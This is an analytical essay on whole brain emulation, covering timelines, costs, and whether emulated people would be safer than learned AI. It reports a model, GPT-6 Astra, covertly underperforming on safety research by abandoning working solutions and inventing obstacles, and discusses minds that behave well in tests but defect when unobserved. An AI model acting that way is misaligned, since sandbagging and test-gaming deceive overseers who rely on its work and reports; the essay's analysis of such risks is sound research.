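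Copying a particular person would take longer in the second case if that person's own receptor levels matter. The 30 scans in the earlier example would add five to ten years.

The third case would require a far more powerful computer as well as a new instrument. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimates that simulating the states of protein complexes would take 10²⁷ FLOP/s, about 150 million times what 100,000 H100 chips can do in ordinary arithmetic. If computing power for a given budget keeps tripling every two years, closing that gap would take 34 years. If it grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, closing the gap would take 56 years. Expansion microscopy can label perhaps 20 kinds of protein over several rounds, but a cell contains thousands, and a label for a protein doesn't necessarily show what state it is in.

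Sandberg's model also suggests that emulation could be infeasible if it requires very fine detail. The model's limit is about 10²⁷ million instructions a second, which Sandberg equates with tracking proteins. That is ten million times the roadmap's figure for proteins, so it is unclear which level of detail the limit rules out.

The third case applies only if an emulation has to copy the molecular states of a particular brain. If molecules matter mainly because they determine how synapses change, researchers could learn those rules from cells in dishes and leave the molecules out of the scan. The second case would then apply.

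### What AI speeds up

All these dates could be earlier if AI takes over much of the research. AI already speeds up neuron tracing and proofreading, and it could help researchers design experiments and fit models to data. But some experiments would still have to wait for cultured neurons to mature or for a mouse to learn a maze.

If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

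1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If tracing and modelling take 60% of the time and AI makes them 80 times faster, the whole project becomes only about 2.5 times faster, because the other 40% takes as long as before. The Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse connectome allowed up to 17 years, including about five years of imaging on 20 electron microscopes. Software that eliminated proofreading would not have shortened the imaging, although buying more microscopes could have.

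Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. Laboratory work also requires expensive equipment and skills that take years of practice. These obstacles are less fundamental than how fast neurons grow, because AI could eventually control robots and design simpler equipment.

### A year after human-level AI?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives the following estimates of how long each stage of a human emulation would take if AI could already do all the intellectual work.

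| Stage | Time | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Two to four batches of cultured neurons, each taking 1–3 months to mature |
| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | One or two attempts |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Very large numbers of microscopes working in parallel |

The stages mostly have to happen in order, so together they would take 7 to 20 months. The author concludes that emulation would take at least about a year and could plausibly arrive several years after human-level AI, but probably not several months after.

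The mouse stage looks too short for an emulation that has to keep learning. An error in a learning rule may take months to appear, and researchers would have to compare the emulated mouse with a living one, which they can't speed up. They could save time by recording living mice in advance. Two to four months would be enough to test whether the emulation walks, sleeps and remembers a maze, but not whether its personality stays stable for years.

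The plan also goes straight from mice to humans. Human neurons differ from rodent neurons in their dendrites and possibly their receptors, so a method that works in a mouse could miss something that matters in a person. Since scanning destroys the brain, a cautious team would probably try the method on a monkey first, which would add another round of scanning and behavioural tests.

The human scan depends on equipment that doesn't exist. The 16,000 fast microscopes mentioned earlier would take a year to scan the brain, so finishing in three months would require about 64,000. Four rounds of labels would raise that to 256,000. To keep to the schedule, manufacturers would have to start building the microscopes before the mouse tests had shown which molecules to measure.

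Other developments could speed up the process. If researchers have already emulated a fly and mapped a mouse by the time human-level AI arrives, part of the work will be done. Accurate molecular simulations could replace most of the cell cultures, although the author expects researchers would still need at least one batch to check the results.

A new scanning method might also help, but the author doubts that even superintelligent AI would find a fundamentally better one. Any method has to extract petabytes of information from features about 15 nanometres across, spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. X-rays can image preserved tissue without slicing it, but at current speeds, imaging a human brain this way would take millions of years.

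A year looks more like a minimum than a typical estimate. A few years is more plausible for the first two cases, even with generous funding. In the third case, AI would first have to invent the instrument, and the memo's schedule doesn't apply.

### Which is likely to come first?

The memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten (2031 to 2036). By late 2026, learned systems were already doing a substantial share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

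AI that leads a quarter of the work at one company is still far from replacing its researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one designed by people, which the models hadn't seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and the other 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

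Brain emulation has far fewer researchers than AI, and its experiments are slower. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on it. An AI researcher can test many ideas on a computer in a day, while someone studying how neurons learn may wait months for the cells to mature. Spending on the scale of the AI industry could narrow the gap, but nobody has committed that much.

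Human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before a human brain emulation, and it could help people build one sooner. If such AI arrived in the early 2030s and people used it for this, an emulation that needed only wiring and typical cell properties might be running before 2040, several years earlier than at the present pace.

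## Would an emulated person be safer than a learned AI system?

The main safety argument for brain emulation is that a faithful copy of a decent person would have that person's values from the start, so nobody would have to design those values. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a possible source of software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". A learned system gets its values from training, and its developers can't be sure what it has learned.

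### The case for emulation

In *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, part of a mailing-list debate, Sandberg (2011) gave one of the fuller versions of the argument. Richard Loosemore had claimed that designers could control the motivation of an artificial mind but not that of an uploaded human. Sandberg replied that designers would first have to find a motivation that stays safe in unforeseen situations. An organisation with rivals and ordinary human biases would then have to program it without serious mistakes. He called human motivation "messy and unreliable, but also a fairly known factor".

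*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book by an economist, also treats emulations as familiar. It describes a society of emulations, or "ems", each with the mental habits of the person it copies. Hanson adds that a new em would remember being the human, so someone would have to convince it that it was the copy.

Familiar motives are useful because people have long experience of managing each other. Police, laws and markets keep unreliable people working together, and Sandberg thinks they could do the same for emulations. This requires that no emulation gets far ahead of everyone else, which Sandberg expects because emulations would start with human abilities and the brain's messy design would make them slow to improve. They would gain brainpower mainly by running faster or in larger numbers.

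Nick Bostrom doubts each of these advantages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 27*. We know how people behave, but not how modified emulations would. Human nature may be a poor template for a powerful mind. It is also unclear whether emulations would gain power more slowly than other AI. Finally, copying a person's values may take more fidelity than copying enough ability to do a job, which is the objection most relevant to biological detail.

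### Competence without character

Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, expects crude emulation to arrive before accurate emulation and to produce a "distorted human-ish mind". Such a mind could still be clever. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. EVR still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt in a bad business venture, couldn't keep a job and divorced twice.

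The comparison is imperfect, because EVR lost one region completely, while a poor emulation would probably have smaller errors throughout the brain. But the case shows that a person can lose judgement and remain intelligent. An employer testing an emulated accountant would notice mistakes in arithmetic long before a slight loss of sympathy or patience, so commercial pressure would do more to correct errors that affect arithmetic than errors that affect character.

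The systems that govern mood, restraint and long-term change depend on receptor levels and plasticity rules, which a standard scan doesn't capture. An emulated brain also has no glands, so its builders would have to supply hormones such as cortisol and the sex hormones from a model of the body.

Builders could fill such gaps with machine learning, adjusting unknown parameters until the emulation behaves well. But training for useful behaviour can settle on any parameters that produce it, and these may differ from the ones in the human brain. Like a worm model that uses synapses to imitate a neuropeptide signal, a trained component in a human emulation could work in ordinary situations and fail in unusual ones. That part of the emulation's character would be learned, so nobody could claim that its values were copied from the person.

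Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains rather than copy one person. If so, their makers couldn't select someone with a long record of honest conduct, because the emulated person would have no past.

### How easily does chemistry change judgement?

A single dose of a common drug can shift moral choices in healthy people. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2015) offered volunteers money in return for electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. After a placebo, people gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. After citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, they gave up about 60 and 73 pence. After levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, they gave up about 35 pence in both cases, so they no longer showed extra concern for the stranger.

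Longer exposure can do more damage. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 people with Parkinson's disease for several years. About half of those who took dopamine agonists, drugs that mimic dopamine, developed compulsive behaviour such as gambling or overspending within five years, compared with about one in eight of those who never took them. Doctors don't prescribe these drugs at random, so the drugs may not have caused the whole difference, but the behaviour often faded after patients stopped taking them.

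Hormones can also disturb the mind at high doses. In 1972 the Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program reported on hospital patients taking prednisone, a synthetic relative of cortisol. Psychiatric reactions occurred in 1.3% of those on 40 milligrams a day or less and in 18.4% of those on more than 80.

Sleep loss makes people worse at learning from bad decisions. William Killgore and colleagues (2006) tested 34 healthy adults on a card game in which some decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run. When rested, the players learned to avoid those decks, but after about 49 hours awake, they chose them more often as the game went on. An emulation that reproduced waking activity but not the restorative effects of sleep might become impaired in the same way after two subjective days.

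Some popular examples are much weaker. A 2005 experiment found that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more willing to trust a stranger with money. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated it with 677 participants and found no overall effect.

The evidence on the dopamine-related gene COMT is similarly doubtful. People differ in one amino acid of the enzyme it encodes, and one version breaks down dopamine more slowly. In 2001 Michael Egan and colleagues reported that the difference explained about 4% of the variation in one type of error on a card-sorting test. But a 2008 meta-analysis by Jennifer Barnett and colleagues found little support for an effect on cognition, except possibly a very small one on IQ.

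A wrong COMT value would therefore probably do little harm by itself, though it could matter somewhat more in an emulation than in a living person. In someone born with the slower enzyme, the rest of the brain has had a lifetime to adjust, whereas an emulation would receive the wrong value suddenly, as if it had taken a drug.

The drug studies also don't show that small modelling errors would make an emulation dangerous. Even at the highest doses of prednisone, more than 80% of patients had no psychiatric reaction. Receptor levels vary between people, and most people aren't violent or treacherous. An emulation with typical human settings might be a different decent person. That would be good enough if its makers wanted only a generic human mind, but not if they trusted the emulation because they trusted the original person.

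### Failing outright and drifting

Obvious failures are the easiest to deal with. If an emulation had seizures, spoke nonsense or remained silent, its makers would switch it off. One that was permanently confused, as if drunk, would also do limited harm because nobody would put it in charge of anything.

An emulation would be more dangerous if it recognised old friends, did its job and passed a personality test, then slowly changed. A slightly wrong plasticity rule or a hormone level that never returns to normal after stress could cause this change. By the time anyone noticed, the emulation might have responsibilities, secrets and copies.

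Slow change is also hard to attribute to a fault, because people change anyway and the original is no longer alive for comparison. Makers could start many copies from the same scan and give them different lives. If all of them became more suspicious, the model would be a more likely cause than their experiences. But this test would be slow, because the compulsions in the Parkinson's study could take years to appear, and an emulation running at five times human speed would still need a year to live through five years.

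Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If an emulation passes N independent tests without failing, its makers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/N. To show with the same confidence that the emulation would betray its employers in fewer than one in 10,000 situations, they would need about 30,000 tests with no failures. At the earlier estimate of $68,000 an hour for chips, 30,000 one-hour tests would cost about $2 billion. The result would apply only to situations like those tested, and only if the emulation couldn't tell when it was being tested.

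Hanson treats this last problem as partly an advantage, because emulations in unusual situations would suspect a simulated test and so be especially loyal. This works only while they are unsure whether they are being tested. An emulation that learned to recognise real opportunities for disloyalty could take them and still behave well in every test.

### People are not reliably good

Even a perfect copy could be dangerous, because it would reproduce a cruel person's cruelty. Bryan Caplan, commenting on Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), draws the opposite conclusion from Sandberg about the familiarity of emulated minds. He expects biological humans to stay in charge of politics and business if artificial minds are psychologically like robots, but if they are like humans, he expects them to do terrible things to the first generation of people who meet them.

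Careful selection could reduce this risk. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) recommends choosing, testing and cultivating early emulations for benevolence. A competitive market would select for productivity rather than benevolence. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand most productive people, who might work 12 hours a day. He also expects them to be unusually agreeable and conscientious, so selection for productivity need not favour bad character.

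An emulation's values can also change even if the copy has no faults. In Hanson's scenario, ems adapt to a world where, for example, most workers are temporary copies that end after a short task, and so they come to reject many values that people now hold. An emulation might start with the original person's view of death and lose it within a few subjective years.

### Copied workforces

Copying gives an emulation's owner a kind of control over staff that no employer has had. Shulman describes how an owner could save an emulation when it is rested and motivated, start a copy from that saved state whenever a short task comes up, and delete the copy afterwards. This might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

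The same method could make emulations reliably loyal. The owner could put copies through staged temptations, observe their software directly and keep the version that passes. The owner would then end each working copy before experience could change its values. Shulman calls a group of emulations that accept this treatment for a shared cause a superorganism.

Frequent resets would also reduce how much biology the emulation has to capture, because errors in learning rules couldn't accumulate for years if no copy ran for longer than a day. But the interval between resets might have to be very short, because in the earlier example, a 1% error in one constant of a plasticity rule strengthened a synapse by 22% in an hour. Resets would also erase whatever the copy learned on the job, so its successors would have to rely on notes.

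Shulman recognises that these tools could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well. Copies of one saved state could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force without any ideological drift, with as many as one official for every other resident. The copies might also be more willing to fight. An attack that killed 90% of the attackers would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

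Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, argues that shared values are costly to maintain and that large groups rarely manage it. An owner who allowed only short-lived copies of one central emulation would lose much of what the copies learn in different jobs, because there may be no way to merge their minds afterwards. Ordinary property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits at lower cost. This is a good reason to doubt that superorganisms would take over the whole economy. The argument is weaker for police and soldiers, since a ruler might accept lower productivity in exchange for loyalty.

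Copying also concentrates risk. Suppose one candidate in a hundred has a dangerous flaw that no test detects. Among a million separately chosen people, about 10,000 would have it, and the other 990,000 could help stop them. If a single candidate is copied a million times, there is a 99% chance that no copy has the flaw and a 1% chance that all of them do. Learned systems have the same weakness, because companies run huge numbers of copies of one model. The danger is more distant for emulations, since a million of them at 34,000 chips each would need 34 billion chips.

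### Speed, isolation and editing

Caplan points out that a small risk of conflict in each generation adds up quickly if generations pass quickly. Hanson takes 1,000 times human speed as typical for an em. At that speed an em society lives through 1,000 years in one calendar year, or 40 generations of 25 years. If each generation has an independent 1% chance of starting a serious conflict with humans, the chance of at least one within a year is

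1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

Over ten calendar years it is 98%. At five times human speed, the same period contains only two generations, and the chance is about 2%. The calculation shows why speed matters so much, though its assumption of independence is doubtful, since a society that survives its first few generations may have learned how to keep the peace.

On present hardware, delays in sending messages between chips would keep a detailed emulation far below 1,000 times human speed. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. This second idea conflicts with the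 need for fidelity, because makers who didn't understand what they had copied would find it harder to recognise a fault in it.

A fast emulation would also be isolated. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-minute wait for a human reply would feel like nearly 17 hours. The emulation could talk normally only with others running at a similar speed, and Hanson calculates that they would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays. Its human supervisors would seem to write only a few words a day. Nobody knows how a subjective century of such isolation would affect a person's loyalties.

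Editing would weaken the inherited-values argument most directly. Shulman expects operators to alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery and genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but the operators could delete the failures and copy the few that worked better. Competition could push them to accept changes that raise productivity at some risk to sanity or values. Anna Salamon makes a similar point in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. She describes emulations as a "relatively known quantity" at first, but says editing could quickly make them inhuman. An edited emulation might still remember being the trusted original, which would make the change harder to notice.

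### Theft

An emulation of a good person could still be misused if someone stole a copy. Thieves could force it to work, question it for secrets or edit it until it cooperated. Hanson expects most emulations to fear that theft could lead to slavery and torture. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has a similar worry, that people could bootleg digital minds like other software and erase or edit them at will.

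Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger depends largely on whether defenders or attackers have the advantage in computer security. If owners can protect their processors, emulation looks comparatively safe, and publishing the technology openly would probably make it safer. If attackers can easily take over other people's computers, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states, and openness may add to the danger. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research.

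This risk also depends on how much biological detail the emulation includes. A five-compartment emulation with 2.7 petabytes of synaptic data would take 25 days to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A learned system with two terabytes of parameters, a size chosen for illustration, would take less than half an hour. To run the emulation at full speed, the thieves would need about 34,000 chips, and few groups other than governments and large companies could supply that many. A simpler or well-compressed emulation would be easier to steal and run.

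### Where a learned system's values come from

When Sandberg wrote in 2011, the usual alternative to emulation was a machine whose designers would have to specify its goals. Large language models instead learn about human values in detail from human writing, and developers then train them further to act on some of those values. They therefore differ less from emulations than the machines discussed in 2011 would have.

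Knowing what a kind person would do is different from being motivated to do it. A language model only simulates human conduct, so it may stop acting like a person in situations its training didn't cover. An accurate emulation would have an advantage there, because it would respond to a new situation through the same processes as a person. An emulation with trained patches would have less of this advantage.

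A learned system can go wrong in ways its developer didn't intend. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, compared with about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on improving AI capabilities. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

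This is evidence against trusting learned systems, but it doesn't clearly favour emulated people. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. A human employee with similar doubts might also work slowly and make excuses. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. An emulation with excellent values could cause its employer the same problem.

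### Can developers inspect and test them better than people?

A common reply to the case for emulation is that developers can examine a learned system far more closely than anyone can examine a person. They can read every internal value, run the same model thousands of times and change one word of its instructions to see what happens. OpenAI's comparison depended on such repetition. A human employee given the same task twice under different descriptions would remember the first attempt.

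The reply holds when AI is compared with biological people, but only partly when it is compared with emulated ones. An emulation's makers could also read all its variables, reset it and repeat the task. The main differences are cost and knowledge. Thousands of trials are routine for a language model but would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a detailed emulation at the price given earlier. Both kinds of mind are hard to interpret, but researchers can already experiment on language models, while no human emulation exists to study. Designers can build AI to be understood, as Bostrom points out, but they mostly have not, since they train today's systems without knowing in advance how they will work inside.

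Developers' extensive access to their models hasn't made their safety claims secure either. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low will weaken if the models' abilities keep growing.

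A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so they are using the same model that its developer tested, although instructions and stored notes can still change its behaviour. An emulation that learns would change slightly every day, so old test results would gradually become less reliable. Its makers could freeze or reset it, but it would then form no lasting new memories.

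Learned systems are also easier to correct. Developers can train a system further, or discard it and release another. Further training is routine, though it can have side effects, as when the gap in OpenAI's model grew during reinforcement learning. The makers of a flawed emulation could try to persuade, teach or edit it, but they have no established method for changing one value without changing the rest of the person.

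| | Emulated person | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of values | The person or people scanned, plus anything the builders estimated or trained | Human writing, then further training |
| Behaviour in new situations | Human, if the emulation is accurate | Hard to predict from training |
| How long tests stay valid | Until learning changes the emulation | Until the developer changes the model, though instructions and notes also matter |
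| Repeated testing | Possible but very expensive | Routine |
| Correcting a fault | Persuasion, teaching or risky editing | Further training or replacement |

An accurate emulation of a carefully chosen person, running at about human speed on secure computers, might well be more trustworthy in a crisis than a current learned system. But that emulation would need the most biological detail, and its makers would need years to check that its character was stable. An early emulation, with typical receptor levels and partly trained learning rules, would offer much weaker assurance. Its makers would also have far fewer chances to test it than developers have to test a language model.

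Moral concerns also limit how emulations should be tested. If an emulated person can suffer, putting it through 30,000 staged temptations and deletions may be seriously wrong, even if this makes the final version safer. The same concern could apply to learned systems, but it is harder to dismiss for an emulation, which remembers a human life and can ask its makers to stop.

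## Does working on brain emulation make the arrival of advanced AI safer?

Funders can only pay for research that might lead to an emulation, and that research could affect AI even if nobody ever emulates a human. Other people could use its early results to build AI that is more capable but no safer. AI developers could also learn something from them about motivation or robustness.

### Bostrom's two worries

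Bostrom expected that attempts at emulation would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude emulation. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's principles without copying a whole brain. Its builders could make it work without fully understanding it, and unlike an emulated person, it wouldn't start with human values. Bostrom preferred AI derived from mathematical principles, because its programmers would have to know what they were doing.

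That comparison has changed since 2014. Developers built today's AI by training huge networks whose inner workings they only partly understand, so the main alternative to neuromorphic AI now has the fault Bostrom wanted to avoid.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, describes the relationship between a design's safety and its similarity to a human brain as a J-shaped curve. As a design becomes more like a human brain, it first becomes less safe, because it is messier and harder to align. It becomes safer again only when it is close enough to a real brain to include traits such as compassion. Eth places a model of a generic human brain between neuromorphic AI and the emulation of a particular person. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, so they might not reach the safe end of the curve.

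Bostrom's second worry is that emulations would only postpone a more dangerous step. The brain's design limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, so people or emulations would probably still build artificial superintelligence. The world would then face two risky transitions instead of one.

Let A be the chance of catastrophe if superintelligent AI arrives without emulations, E the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and B the chance of one when superintelligence follows them. Having emulations first is safer only if

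E + (1 − E) · B < A

If A is 20% and E is 5%, for example, B has to be below about 16%.

B may be lower than A for several reasons. The summary in *Superintelligence 27* mentions that emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have a smaller advantage over them. They would also find it easier to control an AI only slightly smarter than they were. Eth adds that people could scan careful, ethical researchers and have them work on AI safety. These emulations could also give an AI far more feedback about human values than biological people can.

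Much of Eth's case depends on how fast emulations would run, and he cites Hanson's estimate that they might think 1,000 times as fast as people. A detailed emulation on present chips might run about five times as fast as a person. Eth also acknowledges that fierce economic competition among emulations could lead firms to neglect safeguards.

Spillover makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose B is 10%, so the total risk with emulations first is 14.5%, and neuromorphic AI would carry a 30% risk. Trying to build emulations then reduces the overall risk only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI instead is below about 35%. Nobody knows the real values, but in this example a moderate chance of spillover cancels a sizeable benefit.

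The calculation applies only if emulations come first, and forecasts suggest that AI will.

### The case that the research does harm

Some opponents extend the worry about spillover to almost all work on emulation. An emulation needs accurate models of many parts of the brain, and researchers will understand the easier parts years before the harder ones. Well before they can emulate a person, they will have partial models that reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent. AI companies are better equipped than neuroscientists to turn those models into products. On this view, a project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem makes the world more dangerous, and most projects will end in that range.

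A single secret project could in theory avoid the problem, but it would have to keep its methods secret for many years. People change jobs, and knowing that a method works helps others rediscover it.

Filling gaps in the biology with trained components makes the problem worse. Each component can make the emulation more capable without making it more human, and also shows AI developers how to combine brain-derived parts with their own.

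History offers little support for this fear so far. By one count, neuroscience was a direct cause of only two of 20 major advances in deep learning, the neural network itself in 1958 and a design for image recognition in 1989. A rough calculation from 2026 puts the effect of spending $100 million on emulation research at

3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

of faster AI progress. The 3% is neuroscience's assumed share of AI progress, and the 7% is the share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending that the money would represent.

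Opponents reply that little has spilled over into AI because brain emulation has made little progress. An average over past decades could indeed miss a single large discovery. But their reply is hard to test, because if they are right, no harm would be visible until researchers are close to success. Still, there is demand for such a discovery. Flourish, a company that has reportedly raised $500 million, wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

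### Would a wiring map reveal learning or motivation?

Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about one part of the research. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) Byrnes distinguishes the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum, which run large-scale learning algorithms, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain mostly specialised circuits. These circuits produce drives such as hunger and social instincts, and help determine what the rest of the brain finds rewarding.

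Byrnes wants researchers to understand the drives long before they understand the learning algorithms. If the algorithms came first, developers could build powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), he distinguishes AI that people control from AI that has social instincts of its own, and only the second kind would need a design for those instincts.

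Byrnes thinks neuroscience is moving in the wrong order, because researchers with a talent for algorithms mostly study the cortex. Connectomics could help correct this, because a wiring map would help researchers work out the different jobs of the hundreds of small circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A map of an adult's cortex, by contrast, mostly records what that brain has learned, much as a language model's parameters record what the model has learned, and gives only indirect evidence of the learning algorithm.

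The evidence from flies partly supports this. Wiring explains their inborn feeding reflex well but probably explains much less about circuits that learning has shaped. But drives also depend on chemical signals that travel outside synapses. A map of the hypothalamus without neuropeptides and their receptors would miss many of these signals, and Byrnes would like researchers to add them. Connectomes also contain some clues about learning, such as how closely two synapses between the same pair of cells match in size.

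The two sides therefore disagree most about what the maps would reveal first. Opponents of emulation expect partial knowledge to expose the brain's learning algorithms, while Byrnes expects it to expose the brain's motivation. Both could be right about different kinds of research:

| Research | Why an emulation needs it | What AI developers might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of the cortex | Existing knowledge and memories | Little about how the brain learned them |
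| Wiring and receptors of the hypothalamus and brainstem | Drives, mood and social instincts | Ideas for reward signals, which could help with alignment |
| Plasticity rules | Learning for months or years | Possibly a better learning algorithm |
| Trained components that fill gaps | Behaviour nobody can yet explain | Working parts for other AI systems |

This suggests that mapping carries less risk of spillover than measuring how neurons learn, even though an emulation may need both.

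### How the required detail affects the risk

If wiring and typical cell properties were enough for an emulation, most of the remaining work would be scanning and tracing. Researchers could finish an emulation without learning much about how neurons change. The period in which they understood something useful to AI developers but couldn't yet build the emulation would be relatively short.

The result might be a frozen emulation, though, and opponents doubt that it would be much use, because it couldn't develop new ideas over hours or days and language models already handle short tasks. An emulation that could do long research projects would need the plasticity rules, which are also the part of the biology most likely to improve AI. Based on the rough dates given earlier, requiring compartments, neuromodulators and measured learning rules would extend the risky period by about three to seven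 years, and the most sensitive knowledge would be produced during that period.

The order of the work also matters. Byrnes suggests that if researchers already had complete human connectomes when they worked out the brain's algorithms, emulation might follow soon after brain-like AI. The "detail-first" strategy that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend reverses this order. It wastes less money on inadequate scans, but it means researchers find out sooner how neurons work and learn.

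Even after the scans are done, emulation could take years longer than brain-like AI. AI developers can replace any part of the brain they don't understand with an artificial one, but someone copying a person can't do this freely. The scans might also lack essential molecular data.

All these arguments assume that AI still has a lot to gain from neuroscience. Language models now do a substantial share of AI research without a new theory of the cortex, although Byrnes expected in 2023 that they would stop improving before they could transform the world. If they reach human level in the early 2030s, discoveries about the brain will have had little time to make AI either more capable or safer.

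### What an hour of emulated work would cost

If someone does produce a trustworthy emulation soon after human-level AI, it would need about 20,000 H100 chips, according to an estimate in the one-year timetable described earlier. At $2 per chip per hour, those chips would cost $40,000 an hour. For that money, an employer could hire a senior professional at $200 an hour for 200 hours. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of an AI model that needs 8 to 16 chips, or 200 copies of a future model that needs 100.

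The estimate assumes that engineers can delete many weak synapses and store many numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The table shows how other assumptions affect the price of an hour of the emulation's work.

| Assumption | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|
| 20,000 chips, human speed | $40,000 |
| 20,000 chips, five times human speed | $8,000 |
| 40,000 chips because no synapses can be deleted, human speed | $80,000 |
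| 20,000 chips, five times human speed, after chip prices fall 1.4-fold a year for ten years | About $280 |
| A compressed version that needs only Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, human speed | About $30 |

Falling chip prices could eventually make emulations competitive with human professionals, but not with AI, because AI would run on the same cheaper chips.

Simplifying the neurons would do little to reduce the number of chips, since most of the memory holds synapses. A price of $200 an hour at human speed allows only 100 chips, with 8 terabytes of fast memory in total, or less than half a bit for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. But simpler neurons could make the emulation faster. With five compartments per neuron, each chip needs about 11 microseconds to update its 4.3 million neurons. At ten times human speed, it would have only 10 microseconds for each step, including the time to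 send messages.

The $30 version would require engineers to train a much smaller network to imitate the emulation, which would produce a simulation of the person rather than an emulation. To learn how someone's beliefs change over a year, the smaller network might need a year of the emulation's experience. Running the emulation for that year at $40,000 an hour would cost about $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times human speed.

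These prices rule out a large emulated workforce. The world is forecast to have 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and 1% of them would run 20 emulations. Jacob Cannell argues in Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop report that emulation must cost no more than human-level AI to make economic sense.

A small group of emulated advisers is less far-fetched. Ten of them working 2,000 hours each would cost $800 million a year, which a government or a large AI company could afford. But scanning would destroy each adviser's brain, and the living person could have done the job for an ordinary salary. Emulation would add only speed, copying and the ability to restart from a saved state, and these advantages would have to justify the expense, the adviser's death and the risk of a faulty copy.

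### How long would AI development have to stop?

Without a halt to AI development, the first emulations would face AI that had kept improving while researchers built them. The person who made the cost estimate therefore thinks emulations would matter mainly during a global moratorium. The moratorium would have to last long enough to build an emulation, which would probably take at least a year.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a far shorter delay. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Smaller-scale research continued, and the decision didn't bind other companies. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier,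 Part 2'* (December 2026) and estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Anthropic planned a short delay, so the episode says little about how long a treaty would last. But it shows how much more governments or companies would have to do. If a pause has the same chance of collapsing each month and lasts m months on average, its chance of surviving for T months is

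e^(−T/m)

A pause that lasts six weeks on average has a 0.02% chance of lasting a year. The chance rises to 37% if the average is one year and to 72% if it is three years.

Research done now could shorten the pause that emulation requires. The same author guesses that an extra $100 million would save only about 0.3 months, because human-level AI could quickly redo most of the work. If building an emulation takes 12 months, there is at most a 0.9% chance that a pause would collapse within the time saved. He then assumes a 1% chance of a world in which a moratorium exists and emulations are useful, and a ten-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time. Using 0.3% instead of the 0.9% maximum, he gets

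0.3% × 1% × 10% = 0.0003%

or three in a million for $100 million.

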